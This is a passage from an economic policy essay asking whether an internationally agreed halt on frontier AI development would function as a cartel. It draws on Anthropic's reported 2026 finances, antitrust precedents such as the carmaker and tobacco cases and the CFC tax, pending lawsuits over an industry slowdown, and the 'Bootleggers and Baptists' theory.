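Anthropic has published the most recent and most detailed accounts of any company whose main business is frontier AI. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), it spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. That figure covers both training new models and running finished ones. The calculation below assumes, as a guess, that half went on research and training.

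It also needs the company's future bills. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all on compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. The table multiplies the third-quarter figures by four and shows what a halt might do, in billions of dollars a year.

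| | Revenue | Compute | Other costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt, third-quarter pace | 67.8 | 39.6 | 30.5 | −2.3 |
| Halt, and Anthropic can stop paying for research compute | 67.8 | 19.8 | 30.5 | 17.5 |
| Halt, but it must pay the bills already due | 67.8 | 70.7 | 30.5 | −33.4 |
| The same, and sales double | 135.6 | 70.7 | 30.5 | 34.4 |

In the second row, R is $19.8 billion a year, and the halt turns a small loss into a healthy profit. People who talk of a cartel have this result in mind. But Anthropic could not simply cancel its contracts. According to Zvi, it has agreed to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion whether or not it uses the computers. If it had to pay next year's bills and its sales stayed flat, it would lose more than $33 billion. The cash loss would be somewhat smaller, because the other costs include about $2 billion a quarter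 in non-cash charges for matching donations.

The fourth row shows a way out. Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it can supply, and in the third quarter it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at high prices. A halt would immediately free research chips to serve those customers. To break even on next year's bills, Anthropic would need about 50% more revenue than its third-quarter pace, and by Sacra's estimate it had already achieved a good part of that increase in October.

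A halt might well raise Anthropic's profits for a few years, but its shareholders would still lose, because they paid a price based on expected growth. The shares opened 34 per cent above their issue price on the first day of trading, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). An investor who wants a 10 per cent yearly return would pay about $175 billion for a company that earned $17.5 billion a year for ever. Even if all of Anthropic's $67.8 billion in yearly revenue were profit, the company would be worth only about $680 billion on the same basis, a third of its market value.

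A temporary halt would postpone the growth instead of cancelling it. At the same 10 per cent discount rate, a five-year delay takes about $760 billion off a value of $2 trillion. Profits of $17.5 billion a year over those five years, discounted at the same rate, would give back about $66 billion. To compensate shareholders fully, Anthropic would have to make about $200 billion a year in profit during the halt. In the second row of the table, that would mean charging customers 3.7 times as much without losing any of them, while Chinese competitors sold a model almost as good for half the present price.

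These figures assume that investors are right about Anthropic's prospects. The Korea Times reports growing doubts about whether returns will justify the spending on AI, and if the company is worth a quarter of its price, a halt would cost a quarter as much. A halt would also remove the risk that a rival's next model ruins Anthropic, which is worth something to a cautious shareholder.

A halt would affect other leaders differently. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was slightly larger than its revenue, so it has more to save by halting, though it has also promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars. Google may fit Arrow's argument best. Better AI could take away its enormous profits from search advertising, and it owns its chips, which it could use for other work. Of the four companies that supported a slowdown in September, Google probably has the clearest commercial reason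 to want one, though it probably also needs one least to survive.

### The sum for a state

Governments own few or none of the frontier AI developers. If a halt let American developers earn an extra $100 billion a year, the federal government would collect $21 billion of it at the standard corporate tax rate. Most of the rest would go from American customers to American shareholders. The United States as a whole would gain only the extra that foreign customers paid.

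Suppose foreigners paid $40 billion of that $100 billion, and China, whose developers earn little abroad, paid a net $5 billion. Suppose also that better AI would have added half a percentage point to each country's output in the first year, and that a halt cuts the chance of a catastrophe that year by one percentage point. With economies of roughly $30 trillion and $20 trillion, and a catastrophe that costs one year's output, the sum in billions of dollars is this:

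| First year of a halt | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Rent from foreigners | +40 | −5 |
| Output forgone | −150 | −100 |
| Danger avoided | +300 | +200 |
| Total | +190 | +95 |
| Total if there is no danger | −110 | −105 |

Only the sizes of the economies are real figures. The rest are assumed, and one year's output greatly understates the loss from a disaster that could kill billions of people. But the rent is small compared with the other two entries, and would be under most plausible assumptions. For rent alone to justify a halt, the United States would have to expect better AI to add less than about 0.13 per cent to its output in a year. Forgone output also grows each year, reaching about $750 billion a year by the fifth year in this example, while the rent would probably have shrunk.

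China's position fits the cartel comparison even less well, because China would be one of the two most important members and would lose from the arrangement while others profited. Beijing might sign because it feared the technology, or because it preferred a fixed lag to a growing one.

The halting states would gain powers that do not appear in accounts, such as control over who may use the best models and, under a draft like MIRI's, a veto over other countries' projects. If critics mean this kind of power, the word "cartel" is misleading, because taxing profits would do nothing to reduce it, whereas changing who sits on the council would.

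### Agreements not to improve

Competition authorities have twice pursued carmakers for agreeing to hold back improvements to their cars. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back equipment that reduced pollution from cars. The companies had agreed to share patents without payment and, according to the complaint, to install new devices only on jointly agreed dates. No carmaker then had to fear that a rival would install a device first and show regulators that it worked.

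The companies settled that October without admitting guilt or paying a fine. They promised not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls and to license the patents covered by their agreement. The case did not concern car prices. The manufacturers had avoided the cost of equipment that buyers would not pay much for, since cleaner exhaust mostly benefits other people.

The European Commission concluded a similar case on 8 July 2021. Between 2009 and 2014, engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met to discuss systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills, and told one another that none would clean exhaust much better than the law required. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler escaped a fine of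 €727 million because it had revealed the arrangement. The Commission had never before punished a cartel purely for restricting technical development. It also told the companies which kinds of cooperation it accepted, including a standard filler neck for the tanks.

That distinction would matter for AI companies. A shared method for testing models resembles the filler neck, and an agreed ceiling on what models can do resembles the tank size. But in both car cases the companies held back a safeguard for the public, whereas in a halt they would hold back the capabilities that people fear. A court that asked only whether rivals had agreed to restrain quality would treat a halt like the car cases.

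### Restrictions that governments impose

When a government restricts an industry for good reasons, the companies in it may still profit. The United States banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 2 January 1971. In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, had told a Senate committee that the manufacturers would stop this advertising if Congress exempted them from antitrust law so that they could agree to do it together.

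Advertising is a good example of spending that mostly moves customers between rivals. Federal Trade Commission figures show cigarette companies' spending on advertising and promotion falling from $361 million in 1970 to $252 million in 1971, when a ban on broadcast advertising took effect. Consumption per adult rose slightly over the next three years, partly because broadcasters stopped running most of the anti-smoking messages they had been required to carry alongside the advertisements. The economist Woodrow Eckard concluded in 1991 that the ban had weakened competition, since brands' market shares changed less afterwards and profit margins rose. But by 1975 the companies were spending $491 million, much of it in magazines, on billboards and on promotions.

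The advertising ban worked as a cartel because R was large and G was close to zero. Cigarettes were an old product, and another year of television commercials would not have given them new uses. Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, grew twelvefold in a year, largely because its models could do more work. A halt would resemble the advertising ban only if model improvements had become mainly a way for the leaders to take customers from one another.

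A government took back this kind of windfall in the case of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut production because CFCs destroy the ozone layer. The US Environmental Protection Agency gave existing makers the right to produce what remained, in proportion to their 1986 output. With supply limited by law and demand still strong, prices were bound to rise. The agency estimated that the producers could collect between $1.8 billion and $7.2 billion in windfall profits by the end of the century.

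Congress responded by taxing CFCs. From January 1990, makers and importers paid $1.37 a pound on the most common ones, more than the chemicals had cost a few years earlier, and Congress raised the rate several times. The tax moved a large part of the windfall to the Treasury and encouraged users to switch, without weakening the limits. Rich countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996.

### The lawsuit over the September slowdown

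Some customers have already accused four AI companies of forming a cartel. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California, seeking to represent everyone in the United States who pays for these services. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of a subscription.

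The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei's first essay on 12 September, the day he published it. They think the coordination began earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that they cite a statement signed in July by senior staff at several AI companies, who argued that competitive pressure was too strong for any company to slow down alone and asked governments to support a worldwide effort.

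The plaintiffs accept that a single company may slow down for safety, and they do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or a regulator for rules or an antitrust exemption. They oppose a private "shortcut" that, in the complaint's words as reported by Tom's Hardware, "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability".

These limits follow American law fairly closely. Since a 1961 Supreme Court decision, rivals have been free to lobby together for laws that would reduce competition among them. A private agreement to reduce competition gets no such protection, even if its purpose is good. In 1978 the Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price, and rejected the society's argument that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Congress may restrict competition for the sake of safety, but competitors may not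 agree to do so themselves. Amodei seems to have recognized this problem, since his essay asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver.

A halt that governments agreed by treaty and wrote into law would therefore fall outside the complaint. The plaintiffs' case against the private arrangement also has weak points. They have to prove an agreement, and executives do not obviously agree to anything by praising an essay. Altman's only specific promise that day was to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI, which does not by itself slow research. On 9 November Anthropic released two new versions of its best models, so subscribers have not been left with an old product.

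The case is at an early stage. SpaceXAI asked to be separated from the other defendants and to move the claims against it to private arbitration, which customers often accept in a company's terms of service. The plaintiffs opposed both requests on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let the company split off (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The case was still a proposed class action then, so the plaintiffs could not yet represent other subscribers.

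Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other non-profit groups had asked a different court, in San Francisco, to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing any new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. They rely on California's law against unfair competition. If the groups won, the companies would all stop together and keep selling their existing models. That is roughly what the subscribers complain of, except that the companies would be following a court order rather than an agreement among themselves.

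### An "AI cartel" that is not a halt

The security scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have proposed what they call an AI cartel. Their chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

Vaynman and Volpe do not want to stop AI development, and think that efforts to control AI itself will fail. They argue that civilian and military uses look so alike that inspectors could verify a limit only by seeing algorithms and data that no state would willingly show. They propose that the leading states and companies agree to keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. Members might put a verifiable watermark in every military system, run such systems on special hardware, or develop them on networks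 cut off from civilian ones. Rivals could then see what the others were building and would have less reason to fear the worst.

The proposed AI group is a cartel because membership brings privileges. Members would follow one set of rules and impose stricter ones on everyone else, and a country that wanted advanced military AI from a member would have to adopt the members' standards. The proposal is modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports. Governments formed that group partly to make sure nuclear companies competed fairly, and preventing the spread of weapons became a concern later. Companies would join the AI group to win government business, avoid losing markets and get help with the cost of compliance.

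The scheme doesn't require members to sell less or charge more, which is how cartels usually profit. Members' excess profits would come from keeping outsiders out. Vaynman and Volpe concede that some ways of governing AI could entrench the leading companies and make it harder for others to enter the market. A halt, by contrast, would restrict output as an ordinary cartel does, and it would put inspectors where Vaynman and Volpe think no state would accept them.

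### Would the members gain if there were no danger?

An oil cartel profits its members whether or not oil is dangerous. The charge that a halt would act as a cartel therefore looks strongest if the halting states would want the halt even if advanced AI were harmless.

The two leading countries do not appear to gain a cartel's profits from a halt. Without the danger, the sum above is negative for both. Likewise, in the hypothetical race between a leader and a follower, with a prize of 100 and no risk, the leader can expect 70 from racing and the follower 30, while each gets nothing from a halt. A follower might still prefer a halt if it expected almost certain defeat, as Yamamoto did in the naval race.

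Companies' motives are harder to judge. On the figures above, Anthropic would not want a halt if AI were harmless, unless its managers thought its share price was far too high. But a company that expected to lose the race might want one badly. Zvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as an admission that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over much of its research, and that, beyond admitting evaluators, it will slow down only if the whole industry does. A company would insist on an industry-wide slowdown whether it feared AI or only wanted profits, because slowing down alone achieves little and costs a lot.

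On the day of its listing, Anthropic took a firmer line. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Amodei as promising to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary", whatever the business or political pressure. If Anthropic paused while its competitors carried on, that would be strong evidence against the cartel charge, because a company can't earn a cartel's profits by holding back alone.

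### Do they want outsiders in, and on what terms?

Cartel members, like the parties to a safety agreement, want other producers to join. An oil exporter outside the cartel undercuts its price, and a developer outside a halt can still build the dangerous model. When China Daily complained about a club with its rules already written, it was objecting to the terms of entry.

The Montreal Protocol gave countries two reasons to join. Members banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 richer members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch to substitutes. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. The MIRI draft would give joining countries supervised access to chips, but no seat on the council and no share of what the exempt models earn. Amodei would ask for China's cooperation while continuing to limit its access to chips. Both offers are worse than the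 one that brought the world into the Montreal Protocol, though giving a rival chips is riskier than helping it replace CFCs.

### What do they charge?

A halt could produce rent without a price agreement, but the rent would show up in prices. In the third quarter Anthropic took in $1.71 for every dollar it spent on compute. If half of that compute went to research, it earned about $3.40 for each dollar of compute spent serving customers. If that second figure rose during a halt, while chips got cheaper and models stayed the same, the company would be collecting rent, whereas a fall would mean competition was pushing prices down. Authorities could request the figure every quarter, but companies would have to report the cost of serving customers separately, and Anthropic's figure combines it with research.

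The MIRI draft sets no limit on what the owners of exempt models may charge, and Amodei's promise on listing day didn't mention prices either. A leader could answer the accusation of cartel profits by offering access at close to running cost, but its shareholders would have reason to question that decision.

### Would they give up the windfall?

The American tax on CFCs suggests the most practical test, because it takes away the profit from a restriction while leaving the restriction in place. In the earlier example of a job that costs $2 to run, the leader could charge almost $5 because its better answer was worth an extra $3 to the buyer. A tax of $2.50 on each job done by an exempt model would leave the leader a profit of about 50 cents. The buyer would still pay almost $5, because the leader was already charging as much as the buyer would pay. If the tax went above $3, the buyer would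 move to the follower's model and the tax would raise nothing.

The authority would have to know roughly how much better the exempt model was, and adjust the rate as followers caught up. A tax on profits would avoid that problem, but companies could shift profits between countries or hide them by inflating their costs. Either tax might collect little at first. The third row of Anthropic's table shows no windfall.

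If the US Treasury kept the tax revenue, an Indian customer would pay as much as before, and the American government would become the cartel's main beneficiary. Paying the revenue into a fund like the ozone treaty's, to provide computing for followers or help members without models of their own, would answer much of the complaint about profits. Governments that wanted a halt for safety should find the money easy to give up, because on the figures above the rent was never the main reason to sign. Refusing would make their talk of sacrifice harder to believe, though it would not prove that they wanted the money, since legislatures seldom like sending tax revenue abroad.

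### Why cheating proves nothing

If inspectors caught a member secretly training a larger model, that would not show whether the danger was real or a pretext. Critics would probably take it as proof of a pretext, and supporters as proof that the danger was real and the inspections too weak. A member has a reason to cheat either way, because the others' restraint makes a lead in AI more valuable, much as restraint within an oil cartel makes extra oil more profitable. A government could even cheat because it believes the technology might kill everyone and thinks its own scientists will be careful.

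Vaynman and Volpe argue that no state will risk signing an agreement with its rivals unless any advantage from cheating secretly would be small and short-lived. These conditions don't reveal which members are sincere, because sincere and cynical members face the same temptation to cheat. Good behaviour doesn't reveal it either, since it may only show that the inspectors were competent.

A more useful question is who gets hurt when a member cheats. Cheating in an oil cartel hurts the other members but gives the public cheaper oil, while cheating on a safety agreement puts the public at risk along with the other members. If people outside a halt were glad to hear of a breach, they would be treating the halt as a cartel.

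### Bootleggers and Baptists

The best-known name for mixed motives comes from "Bootleggers and Baptists", a 1983 article by the economist Bruce Yandle. Many towns in the American South banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked them because they closed the legal shops for a day. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists supplied an argument that politicians could repeat in public, and the bootleggers had a reason to stay on good terms with the politicians.

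Yandle argued that a rule tends to last when it has both moral supporters and supporters who profit from it. The bootleggers' profits do not show that the Baptists were lying, and they did not make Sunday drinking any better or worse. Health campaigners were right about cigarettes in 1971, and the tobacco companies still profited from the ban on broadcast advertising. In 1988, after scientists had confirmed the damage to the ozone layer, DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. It was also developing the substitutes its customers would have to buy.

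With AI, one company can be both Baptist and bootlegger. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 10 per cent of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the issue price. They could sincerely fear the next model and still welcome years of selling the present one without a better rival. On the sums above, though, a halt would take away most of their fortune by lowering the value of their shares, and would cost them much more that way than it would bring in from customers. The suspicion of self-interest fits better with measures short of a halt, such as the compulsory tests that Karpf criticised, which would leave Anthropic's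 own growth almost untouched.
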